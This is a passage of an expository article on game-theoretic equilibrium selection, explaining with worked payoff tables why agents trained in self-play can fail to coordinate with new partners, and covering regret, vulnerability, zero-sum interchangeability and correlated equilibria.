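# Equilibrium Selection and the Loss of Correlation After Training

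## Equilibrium, joint play and regret

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the question of which stable pattern of behaviour a group of players will reach when their game has more than one. The question matters in practice for machine learning because agents often train by playing one another and later meet agents they never trained with. Play that was stable in training can then go wrong because the agents have settled on different patterns, or because their pattern depended on a signal or shared history that the new group doesn't have. The second problem is a loss of correlation.

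A game with two players and two actions is enough to show this. Each player picks a or b without seeing the other's pick. Each player gets 1 if the picks match and 0 otherwise. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays b | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, imagine two agents trained with different partners. One agent and its partner learned to play a, and the other pair learned to play b. Both pairs got 1 every time, and no agent could have done better by changing its action. When the a-player meets the b-player, each plays the action it learned and both get 0. Either agent would have got 1 if it alone had switched.

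An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own. It is a property of the whole combination, not of one agent's strategy, so both agents can play strategies from an equilibrium and still have reason to wish they had changed.

### Players, payoffs and best replies

The definitions go back to *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). A finite game has a set of players and, for each player, a finite list of actions and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. A player may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one per action, that add up to 1. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A strategy profile names one strategy for every player. Under a given profile, the probability of each combination of actions is the product of the players' probabilities for those actions,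 and a player's expected payoff is the sum of that player's payoffs weighted by these probabilities. In the coordination game, if the row player plays a with probability p and the column player plays a with probability q, each player's expected payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A player's best reply is a strategy that earns the player the most possible against the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of independent strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. In this game, against a partner that plays a with probability q, action a earns q and action b earns 1 − q. So a is the best reply when q is above 1/2, b is the best reply when q is below 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 both actions and any mixture of them earn the same. The game therefore has three equilibria: both players play a, both play b, or each tosses a fair coin to choose. Nash proved that every finite game has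 at least one equilibrium, but a game can have more than one, and this causes most of the difficulties with trained agents.

The a-player therefore "plays an equilibrium strategy" only in the sense that a belongs to some equilibrium, the one in which the partner also plays a. The profile in which row plays a and column plays b is not an equilibrium, and the agents can't fix it by each acting on its own regret. If both switch at once, row plays b, column plays a, and they get 0 again. Switching would have helped either agent only if the other had kept its action.

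One common way for two agents to learn different actions in the same game is self-play, in which a learning algorithm trains against copies of itself. Self-play is attractive because anyone with a simulator can generate as many games as they like, and MacQueen and Wright list poker, Go and chess among the games in which it has led to superhuman play. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) note in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Agents that keep their training partners then receive the equilibrium payoffs, but in a game with several equilibria, agents paired with other partners may not.

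The best-reply rule shows how chance can determine which equilibrium is reached. Suppose copies of a learner shift towards whichever action has had the higher payoff. If they happen to play a more often than b in the first few rounds, a has the higher payoff, so they play it more, which raises its payoff further. Another run with the same code and payoffs, but different random numbers at the start, can move towards b instead.

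(The term has a second use. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, speak of self-play when copies of one language model face each other in a single round with no communication. That is a test of finished models and involves no training.)

### Joint distributions and product distributions

Nash's theory rests on independence. He assumed that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others", so players who randomise do it separately. Plenty of coordination works differently. Suppose that a pair of agents has learned to watch a light that is green half the time, and that both play a on green and b on red. An observer who sees only their actions would record these frequencies:

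| With the light | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 1/2 | 0 |
| Row plays b | 0 | 1/2 |

Now switch the light off, and let each agent go on playing a half the time, as it did before:

| Without the light | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Row plays b | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Taken alone, each agent plays a and b with probability 1/2 each in both tables. But each agent's expected payoff has dropped from 1 to 1/2.

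Both tables are joint distributions: they assign a probability to every combination of actions. The second is also a product distribution, because each cell is row's probability times column's, here 1/2 × 1/2, as happens when the players randomise independently. No choice of p and q gives the first table. The zero in its top right cell requires p(1 − q) = 0, so either row never plays a or column always does. Both playing a would have probability 0 in the first case, and both playing b would have probability 0 in the second, but the table gives each of these outcomes probability 1/2.

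An agent's marginal strategy is to play each action as often as it does in the joint distribution, but independently of the other agent, so any correlation between their actions is lost. Nothing is lost if the joint distribution is already a product of the agents' marginals. For example, if both agents always play action a, the joint distribution has all its weight in one cell and is a product with p = q = 1.

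Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, call play "factored" when the players act entirely independently, and they treat Nash equilibrium as the model of rational play under that condition. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that a mixed Nash equilibrium is the natural benchmark for agents without a shared signal, and that agents that score above it without communicating must be coordinating by some other means. When agents score above it because of a shared signal, such as a light, their score is a poor predictor of what they will earn without that signal.

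### Two senses of regret

The two players who each toss a fair coin are at a Nash equilibrium. Half the time they fail to match, and each can then see that the other action would have given a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Whether they regret their play depends on whether we assess regret before or after they see the outcome.

The incentive to deviate is the expected gain, before the coins land, from changing one's own strategy while the others keep theirs. Against a fair coin both actions earn 1/2, so the incentive is zero. Hindsight regret is calculated after the coins land, and is the gain that another action would have brought given what the others actually did. For the coin-tossers it is 1 on half the rounds and 0 on the other half.

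| Play in the coordination game | Expected payoff to each | Incentive to deviate | Mean hindsight regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both follow the light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One always plays a, the other always b | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two measures can differ greatly. In one of Nash's examples, each player gets 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Both players choosing by fair coin flip is an equilibrium in this game too. Each player's expected payoff is −4.5, and neither can improve it by changing strategy alone. But in half the rounds their choices don't match, and each gets 11 less than they would have with a match.

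Authors use the word "regret" for both quantities, so it helps to check which one a result refers to. MacQueen and Wright define it as the incentive to deviate, which is the gain from changing one's strategy against the others' strategies. The economist Ehud Kalai studied the hindsight version in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* (2001). He calls an outcome "ex-post Nash" if no player, after seeing what everyone did, would want to revise its own action alone. In his small example, two people each choose between computers I and M. Each person is an extrovert with probability 2/3 and an introvert with probability 1/3. Extroverts get 1 for matching the other person, and introverts get 1 for differing. It is an equilibrium for extroverts to choose I and introverts to choose M. With probability 1/9 both people are introverts, so both choose M and each would rather switch. With probability 4/9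 an extrovert meets an introvert, and the extrovert would rather switch. Somebody therefore regrets an equilibrium choice with probability 5/9.

Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, also ask whether players would stick to their plan once they saw the others' actions. They judge the equilibria of two-player coordination games fragile, because a player would rather wait and see what the other does first. Under some conditions, equilibria are more robust in games with many players. Kalai (2006), in *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, takes k men and k women who each choose heads or tails. A man's payoff is the share of women he matches, and a woman's payoff is the share of men she fails to match. At equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. With k = 1, one of the two always regrets the result. With k = 100, the share of women who choose heads will usually lie between 0.4 and 0.6,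 so a man who switches after seeing the count usually gains at most about 0.2, and this gain shrinks as k grows.

The case k = 1 also shows why one should not read too much into hindsight regret. That game is matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, and choosing by a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2 against any opponent. The loser of a round has hindsight regret despite having made no mistake. A lower expected payoff than in training, or a positive incentive to deviate, does count against a learned strategy, and the a-player has both when it meets the b-player.

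Learning algorithms use a third form of hindsight regret, which reconciles the two measures. It compares the learner's total payoff over many rounds with what a stated alternative would have earned over the same rounds. Suppose the coin-tossers play 1,000 rounds and each matches about 500 times. "Always a" would also have matched about 500 times, because the partner played a about that often. The average regret against that alternative is therefore close to zero, even though the players failed to match in about half the rounds. The alternative "play whatever the partner is about to play" would have matched every time, but no player can carry it out without seeing the partner's coin. Morrill and colleagues apply the same test to correlated play, using the joint play that actually occurred for the comparison.

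### Two ways for learned play to fail

The a-player and the b-player fail because their strategies come from different equilibria and they have no prior agreement about which one to play. No signal is missing, because each pair's play in training was a product distribution and each agent reproduces its own half of it perfectly. The same failure can happen to agents that compute their behaviour during play. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a pursuer and an evader that plan separately. The pursuer finds an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, and the evader finds one in which it turns left, so each has a wrong model of the other.

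The agents with the light fail for another reason. They trained together and agree on the equilibrium, but their strategies depended on correlation, and they lose half their payoff when the light goes off. According to MacQueen and Wright, correlation in machine learning more often comes from the history of play that agents share while they learn, and new partners don't have that history. In this game, the separated agents lose payoff but are still at an equilibrium, the fair-coin one, so neither gains by changing alone. MacQueen and Wright show that in other games, strategies taken from the same trained equilibrium can stop being an equilibrium once the agents play them independently.

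*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two levels of coordination that correspond to these failures. Players have to select an equilibrium before play starts, and if that equilibrium is correlated, they also have to coordinate their actions during play.

Training can produce either failure or both at once. Suppose one run teaches its agents to play a on green and b on red, a second run teaches the reverse, and an agent from the first run meets an agent from the second. If there is no light and each agent falls back on its marginal strategy, they match half the time. If the light returns and each agent follows it as it learned to, they never match.

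## Strategies from different equilibria do not fit together

An equilibrium is a property of the whole combination of strategies, so a strategy from one equilibrium need not fit with a strategy from another. In the coordination game, a row player from any of the three equilibria can meet a column player from any of the three. Of these nine pairings, only the three whose strategies come from the same equilibrium are equilibria. An a-player and a coin-tosser, for example, are not in equilibrium, because the coin-tosser could raise its expected payoff from 1/2 to 1 by always playing a.

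### How often independent choices match

Suppose k conventions work equally well, and each of n players has settled on one independently and uniformly at random. Each player after the first has a 1/k chance of matching the first player's convention, so all n agree with probability 1/k^(n−1).

| Conventions | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/81 |
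| 10 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

A few simple choices can produce many conventions. A task with ten separate either-or choices, such as which side to pass on or who goes first, has 2^10 = 1,024 complete conventions. Two agents from separate runs agree on about five of the ten choices on average, but on all ten in only one of 1,024 pairings. How much this matters depends on the payoffs. If a single mismatch ruins the task, the formula gives the chance of success. If a player's payoff is the share of the other players it matches, its expected payoff is 1/k for any number of players.

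For a given k, agreement is least likely when all the conventions are equally likely. If separate runs reach the conventions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, all n players agree with probability p₁^n + p₂^n + …. When 90% of runs learn a and 10% learn b, two agents match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and five agents all match with probability about 0.59. Anything that tilts separate runs towards the same convention, such as a selection rule or a focal point (an option that stands out to everyone), therefore makes agreement more likely.

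### Regret and vulnerability

Regret, in the sense of the incentive to deviate, doesn't measure how much an agent has lost by leaving its training partner. For this MacQueen and Wright define the vulnerability of a strategy profile s for player i:

Vulᵢ(s, S′₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ), with the minimum taken over all s′₋ᵢ in S′₋ᵢ

Here uᵢ(s) is player i's expected payoff when everyone plays the learned profile s, sᵢ is player i's part of that profile, and S′₋ᵢ is the set of strategy combinations that the other players might use instead. The formula takes uᵢ(s) and subtracts the lowest expected payoff player i could get by playing sᵢ against a combination in that set. Regret instead fixes the other players' strategies and varies player i's.

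The two measures differ in the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Suppose one agent learned to hunt stag in its training run, another learned to hunt hare in a different run, and the two meet. The stag player gets 0 but would have got 3 by hunting hare, a regret of 3. The hare player gets 3 but would have got 4 by hunting stag, a regret of 1.

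Their vulnerabilities are further apart. The stag player earned 4 in training and can fall to 0, so its vulnerability is 4. The hare player earns 3 whatever its partner does, so its vulnerability is 0. Its regret comes from a missed opportunity, but it still earns as much as it did in training.

Training scores would rank these two agents in the wrong order for many populations of partners. If a share q of the partners hunt stag, a stag player earns 4q on average and a hare player earns 3, so stag is the better strategy only when q is above 3/4. For example, if half the partners hunt stag, the stag player averages 2.

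Vulnerability measures how far a player's payoff can fall from its payoff in training, so a strategy with zero vulnerability can still be bad, and we need to know the training payoff as well. In the coordination game, a player that tosses a fair coin has an expected payoff of 1/2 against every possible partner. In Nash's version, where each player gets −10 for a mismatch, the coin-tosser's expected payoff is −4.5 against every partner. Its vulnerability is 0 in both games. The player that always chooses a has a vulnerability of 11 in Nash's version, since its payoff can fall from 1 to −10.

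The result also depends on which partners we include. MacQueen and Wright first let the others play anything, then point out that real players have their own interests and would avoid strategies that make no sense for them. Suppose we add a third action to the stag hunt, sabotage, which always pays the saboteur −5 and its partner −10. If we include every possible partner, the stag player's vulnerability rises to 14. But sabotage is strictly dominated, meaning that another action pays its user more whatever the partner does, and the probability that no-regret learners play such an action falls towards zero. If we include only partners that also learned by self-play, the vulnerability is 4 again. It doesn't fall below 4 because self-play can produce a hare player.

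### When the two sides prefer different equilibria

So far the players have agreed on which equilibria are good. In the coordination game they are indifferent between a and b, and in the stag hunt both prefer stag. In the battle of the sexes they disagree. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
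|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose one company trains an agent for the row position and another trains an agent for the column position. Each company runs self-play several times and keeps a run that ended in the equilibrium it prefers. When these agents play each other, the row agent plays Bach and the column agent plays Stravinsky, so both get 0 in every round. If each agent had instead picked a concert at random, they would have matched half the time and earned 0.75 each on average.

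Each agent has a regret of 1, because giving way would have earned it 1, and a vulnerability of 2. If both companies teach their agents to give way, the row agent plays Stravinsky, the column agent plays Bach, and both get 0 again. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each agent plays its own side's favourite with probability 2/3. The agents then match with probability 4/9 and get 2/3 each on average, which is less than the 1 either would get by always giving way to a partner that never does.

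*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls games of this type bargaining problems. A bargaining problem has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the principals (the people or organisations the agents act for) disagree about which is best. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome gives one player more without giving another less. In a pure coordination problem, the principals are indifferent between the Pareto-optimal equilibria. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a bargaining problem need not involve any temptation to cheat. In the battle of the sexes, for example, nobody gains from a mismatch.

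Sometimes there is an obvious compromise. The battle of the sexes is symmetric, so the players could toss a coin that both can see and go to the concert it picks, which would give each of them 1.5 on average. The agents would need that shared coin when they meet. Stastny and colleagues show that the compromise is less obvious in an asymmetric game, where both choosing Bach gives the players payoffs of 4 and 1, both choosing Stravinsky gives them 2 each, and a mismatch gives them nothing.

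| Way of choosing | Payoffs | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A company that wants the largest total would train its agent to play Bach. One that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible would choose Stravinsky, and one that maximises the product of the payoffs, another standard measure of fairness, would use the coin. All three goals are defensible but lead to different play, so two companies that both want a fair outcome can still produce agents that never match. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

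Fairness does rule out some equilibria. In another of their examples, one equilibrium gives the row player 15 and the column player 10, and the other gives them 1 and 11. The second is Pareto-optimal because the column player gets more there. But under an impartial measure, (1, 11) is only as good as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). Agents whose companies accept impartiality would at least agree to avoid the second equilibrium.

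### Why two-player zero-sum games are different

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. These games can also have many equilibria, but it doesn't matter which one an agent learned. Each entry in the following table is the row player's payoff, and the column player gets its negative.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 3 |
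| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose one training run ends at the equilibrium (top, left) and another ends at the equilibrium (middle, centre). If the row agent from the first run meets the column agent from the second, they play (top, centre). The row player still gets 2, and neither player can gain by changing its own strategy.

This holds in every two-player zero-sum game. Let u(x, y) be the row player's expected payoff when row plays x and column plays y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

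u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′)

Each step uses one best reply:

1. Against y′, the row player does at least as well with x′ as with x.
2. Against x′, the column player holds the row player to no more with y′ than with y.
3. Against y, the row player does at least as well with x as with x′.
4. Against x, the column player holds the row player to no more with y than with y′.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it equal a common payoff v, the value of the game. The pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. No row strategy earns more than v against y′, because x′ is a best reply to y′ and earns v. No column strategy holds x below v, because y is a best reply to x and holds it to v. Swapping the two equilibria in this argument shows that (x′, y) is an equilibrium too. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023)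 states both conclusions, equal payoffs and interchangeable strategies, in a single proposition.

The proof fails at step 2 in the coordination game. Let (x, y) be both players choosing a and (x′, y′) be both choosing b. When row plays b, column's best reply is b, but column's switch from a to b raises row's payoff from 0 to 1 instead of lowering it. Step 2 requires the players' interests to be exactly opposed.

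In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum payoff against opponents that don't play an equilibrium strategy. Since x earns v against y and no other column strategy can make it earn less, x earns at least v against every strategy. No row strategy can guarantee more than v, because none earns more than v against y. This makes x a maxmin strategy, one whose lowest possible payoff is as high as the player can make it. In the table, a row player that always plays top gets 2 against left or centre and 5 if its opponent mistakenly plays right.

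The vulnerability of an equilibrium strategy is therefore zero in these games. The row player's vulnerability to all opponents equals the column player's incentive to deviate, because whatever the column player could gain by changing its strategy, the row player would lose. If training stops slightly short of an equilibrium and the column player could still gain 0.01, the row player's vulnerability is 0.01. This equality does not hold in the stag hunt, where neither player has an incentive to deviate from the stag equilibrium but each has a vulnerability of 4.

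The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), implies that a strategy with this guarantee exists. According to Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), he supposed, against the rules of the game, that the second player knew the first player's choice and replied in the most damaging way. The first player should then make the choice whose worst outcome is best. In matching pennies, one player gets 1 for a match and the other gets 1 for a mismatch. If the players can't randomise, the matching player can be sure of only 0, and its opponent can be sure only of holding it to 1. Von Neumann closed this gap by letting players choose probabilities. If the matching player flips a fair coin, an opponent that knows the coin is fair still doesn't know how it will land, so the matching player can be sure of 1/2 on average.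 Its opponent can hold it to 1/2 in the same way. (The payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs changes none of the comparisons.) Kjeldsen reports that von Neumann also pointed out that any optimal strategy for one player gives the value of the game when paired with any optimal strategy for the other.

Nash called a game solvable if its equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are always solvable. He marked his coordination game "unsolvable", along with a game like the battle of the sexes in which the two good equilibria have payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1). For unsolvable games, he defined a sub-solution as a set of equilibria with interchangeable strategies to which no other equilibrium can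 be added without losing interchangeability. In the coordination game, each of the three equilibria is a sub-solution by itself. Agents from separate runs will be in equilibrium together if their runs reached the same sub-solution.

However, an agent can lose payoff with a new partner even when their strategies are in equilibrium. In another of Nash's examples, each player gets 1 if the other picks its first action and 0 if the other picks its second. Neither player can affect its own payoff, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium and the game is solvable. But an agent that earned 1 in training can earn 0 with a new partner, so its vulnerability is 1.

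In a security game, a defender chooses which targets to protect and an attacker chooses which to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the equilibria of these games are interchangeable even though the payoffs need not sum to zero, and concludes that there is "effectively no equilibrium selection problem" when the attacker can't observe the defender's strategy. The attacker gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, but the defender's payoff can vary with the attacker's strategy.

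A player can look for a maxmin strategy in any game, but outside two-player zero-sum games the payoff it guarantees may be well below what agents earn together. The last column below gives the highest payoff the row player can guarantee.

| Game and learned strategy | Payoff in training | Lowest payoff with another partner | Best guarantee from any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game, always a | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
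| Stag hunt, stag | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Battle of the sexes, Bach | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Zero-sum table, top | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A row player that plays maxmin to secure its guaranteed payoff tosses a coin in the coordination game, hunts hare in the stag hunt, and plays Bach only a third of the time in the battle of the sexes. It gives up some of the gains from coordination even when its partner would have cooperated. Morrill and colleagues consider maxmin play too pessimistic for games with more than two players or with partly shared interests, because it assumes that everyone else is colluding against the player. Nash equilibrium strategies are less pessimistic, but they have no general guarantee against new partners in those games. Some games with more than two players do keep such a guarantee.

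## How a mediator or a shared history correlates play

In the coordination game, the light lets two agents match every time, but they could do equally well without it by both always playing a. In other games, a signal gives the players payoffs they could not get with any set of independent strategies. One example is a game in which two drivers meet at a crossing and each can yield or go.

| | Column yields | Column goes |
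|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken. Against a driver who yields, the payoff is 7 for going and 6 for yielding. Against a driver who goes, it is 0 for going and 2 for yielding. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which one driver yields and the other goes, and one mixed equilibrium. If the column driver yields with probability q, the row driver's expected payoff is 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q for yielding and 7q for going. These are equal at q = 2/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. Both drivers go, and crash, with probability 1/9.

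### Why the drivers obey

Suppose a fair coin determines which of two drivers sees a green traffic light and which sees a red one. If both drivers obey, half the rounds end in yield–go and half in go–yield (row's action first), and each driver gets 4.5 on average.

- A driver who sees red knows that the other sees green and will go. Yielding pays 2 and going pays 0.
- A driver who sees green knows that the other will yield. Going pays 7 and yielding pays 6.

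Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium. But the payoff of 4.5 is slightly less than the 4.67 the drivers get in the mixed equilibrium. The light prevents crashes but also rules out the outcome in which both yield, which has the highest total payoff.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives a distribution for this game that includes that outcome. A mediator picks one of three outcomes at random and tells each driver only their own action.

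| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Row goes | 1/3 | 0 |

Each driver gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. A driver who hears "go" knows the other heard "yield", so going gives 7 and yielding gives 6. A driver who hears "yield" thinks it equally likely that the other heard "yield" or "go", so yielding gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Obeying is better in both cases. No lottery among the three Nash equilibria could give both drivers 5, a total of 10, because the drivers' payoffs add up to at most 9⅓ in any of those equilibria.

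The scheme works because the recommendations are private. If the mediator announced both, a driver who learned that both should yield would go instead and get 7. Yielding is worthwhile only because the other driver may have heard "go", so the mediator can't recommend yielding to both too often. Suppose it does so with probability 1 − 2p and picks each of yield–go and go–yield with probability p. A driver who hears "yield" will obey if 6(1 − 2p) + 2p is at least 7(1 − 2p), which requires p to be at least 1/4. At p = 1/4, each driver gets 5.25. This matches the formula in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) for the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in games of this type.

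In general, let ψ(s) be the probability of the joint action s. The distribution ψ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action j and every alternative k,

Σ ψ(s) [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0, summed over all s in which player i's action is j

Here s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions in s. The sum is player i's expected gain from playing k whenever it hears j. For a driver who hears "yield" in Aumann's distribution, the sum is 1/3 × (7 − 6) + 1/3 × (0 − 2) = −1/3, so the condition holds. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium whose distribution is a product. Because the conditions are linear in the probabilities, a mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Mixtures of Nash equilibria need not be Nash equilibria, and the traffic light is one that isn't.

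The signals can be random events outside the game instead of recommendations, as they were when Aumann (1974) introduced the idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. In one of his examples, which Forges and Ray describe, a device produces A, B or C with equal probability. Row learns only whether the result was A, and column learns only whether it was C. If row goes on A, column goes on C, and each yields otherwise, the drivers produce the one-third distribution above. Forges and Ray explain that a mediator who recommends actions can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium with signals, so the obedience conditions cover every kind of signal.

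The conditions assume that the other players obey, but people don't always. Forges and Ray report an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich (2010) in which subjects playing a version of chicken followed about 75% of the recommendations from devices that were correlated equilibria and 53% of those from devices that weren't. In the crossing game, going on green can still be the better choice when the other driver sometimes disobeys. If the driver who should yield does so only three times in four, the driver who sees green gets 5.25 by going and 5 by yielding. If the driver who should yield does so less than two times in three, both drivers do better when the one who sees green yields.

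### Correlation without a mediator

In his 1987 paper, Aumann argues that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator. In his model, the description of each possible state of the world includes what every player does. The players start with the same probabilities for these states (the common prior assumption). Each player then receives private information and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that information.

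Whenever player i's information leads it to choose action j, j has at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative k. Therefore j also does at least as well as k on average over all these cases, which is the obedience condition for j and k. The distribution of the players' actions is therefore a correlated equilibrium. No player has to randomize, since each knows its own action and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it.

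Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, restate the result so that Nash equilibrium is a special case. If the common prior over actions is a product distribution, a player can infer nothing about the others' actions from its own, and the players are at a Nash equilibrium. In the traffic-light equilibrium, a driver can infer exactly what the other will do from its own action.

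The common prior is the disputed part of the argument. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls it controversial, and Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that Bayesian rationality must lead to correlated equilibrium. Aumann gives an example of what can happen without a common prior. In a two-player zero-sum game, the row player could guarantee itself a payoff of 1, but both players choose other actions, and one of them wins 9 from the other. Each believes it will win with probability 2/3, so each expects to get 3 and neither wants to change, although their payoffs always add up to zero.

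*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) studies players who know that they are all rational, know that they all know it, and so on, but have no common prior. Only a weaker condition, called rationalizability, then follows. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' play that gives weight only to rationalizable actions. In the crossing game this rules out nothing, because going is a best reply to yielding and yielding is a best reply to going. Each driver can therefore reasonably expect the other to yield, so both may go and crash.

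Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. A common prior is more plausible for agents that have watched the same rounds of play than for agents from separate training runs, whose experience differs. Results on no-regret learning show that agents that learn together can also reach correlated equilibrium without having any beliefs about one another.

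### Which deviations a player may consider

In a correlated equilibrium, a player sees its recommendation before deciding whether to obey. Moulin and Vial (1978) proposed a weaker condition, now called coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), in which each player chooses before seeing a recommendation whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action. The mediator's distribution of recommendations is a CCE if no player can raise its expected payoff by committing to a fixed action instead. Forges and Ray illustrate this with the following game from Moulin and Vial.

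| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Suppose the mediator picks (top, left), (middle, centre) or (bottom, right) with probability 1/3 each. A row player who follows it gets (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 on average. Always playing top would give row (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3, always playing middle would also give 8/3, and always playing bottom would give 1. The column player gets 4 by following the mediator and at most 8/3 from any fixed action. Neither player gains by switching to a fixed action, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

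It isn't a correlated equilibrium, though, because a row player who hears "bottom" knows that column has heard "right", and would get 4 by playing top instead of 2 by obeying. Top gives row a higher payoff whatever column does, so bottom is strictly dominated. The game's only correlated equilibrium is always to play (top, left), which gives each player 3.

Every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, because adding up a player's obedience conditions across recommendations for one alternative k gives the condition that the player doesn't gain by always playing k. If every player has two actions, every CCE is also a correlated equilibrium. In the crossing game, for example, committing to go changes a driver's action only when the recommendation is to yield, so it has the same effect as disobeying that recommendation.

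Morrill and colleagues describe these conditions in a common form. A deviation is a rule φ that turns each recommended action into the action the player will take instead. A mediated equilibrium consists of a distribution over joint actions and, for each player, a set of allowed deviations, none of which has a positive expected gain:

E[uᵢ(φ(sᵢ), s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0

The kind of equilibrium depends on which deviations the set contains. In the table, m is the number of actions the player has.

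| Deviations | What the player may do | Number of rules | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Always play one fixed action | m | CCE |
| Internal | Replace one recommended action with another, and otherwise obey | m(m − 1) | Correlated equilibrium |
| Swap | Choose a replacement for each recommended action separately | m^m, including full obedience | Correlated equilibrium |

With three actions, there are 3 external, 6 internal and 27 swap rules. The internal and swap rules lead to the same equilibria because the gain from a swap is the sum of the gains from its separate replacements. If no single replacement has a positive gain, no combination of them does either. (Some authors use "mediated equilibrium" for a different concept, in which players can let a mediator choose their actions for them.)

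Games with several moves allow further kinds of deviation. Morrill and colleagues compare the player to a driver who receives a recommended route through a city. A driver making a causal deviation follows the route up to some point, then ignores it for the rest of the trip. One making an action deviation leaves the route at a single intersection, then follows it again. One making a counterfactual deviation ignores the route until reaching some part of the city, then follows it. They prove that none of the corresponding equilibrium conditions that are practical to compute implies all the others. They also find that standard policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's action probabilities towards higher reward, are implicitly tied to action deviations. The training method can therefore affect which deviations an agent has no incentive to make.

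### Learning from regret

No-regret learning leads to these equilibria without a mediator. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a family of simple rules called regret matching. In the simplest version, a player does the following in each round:

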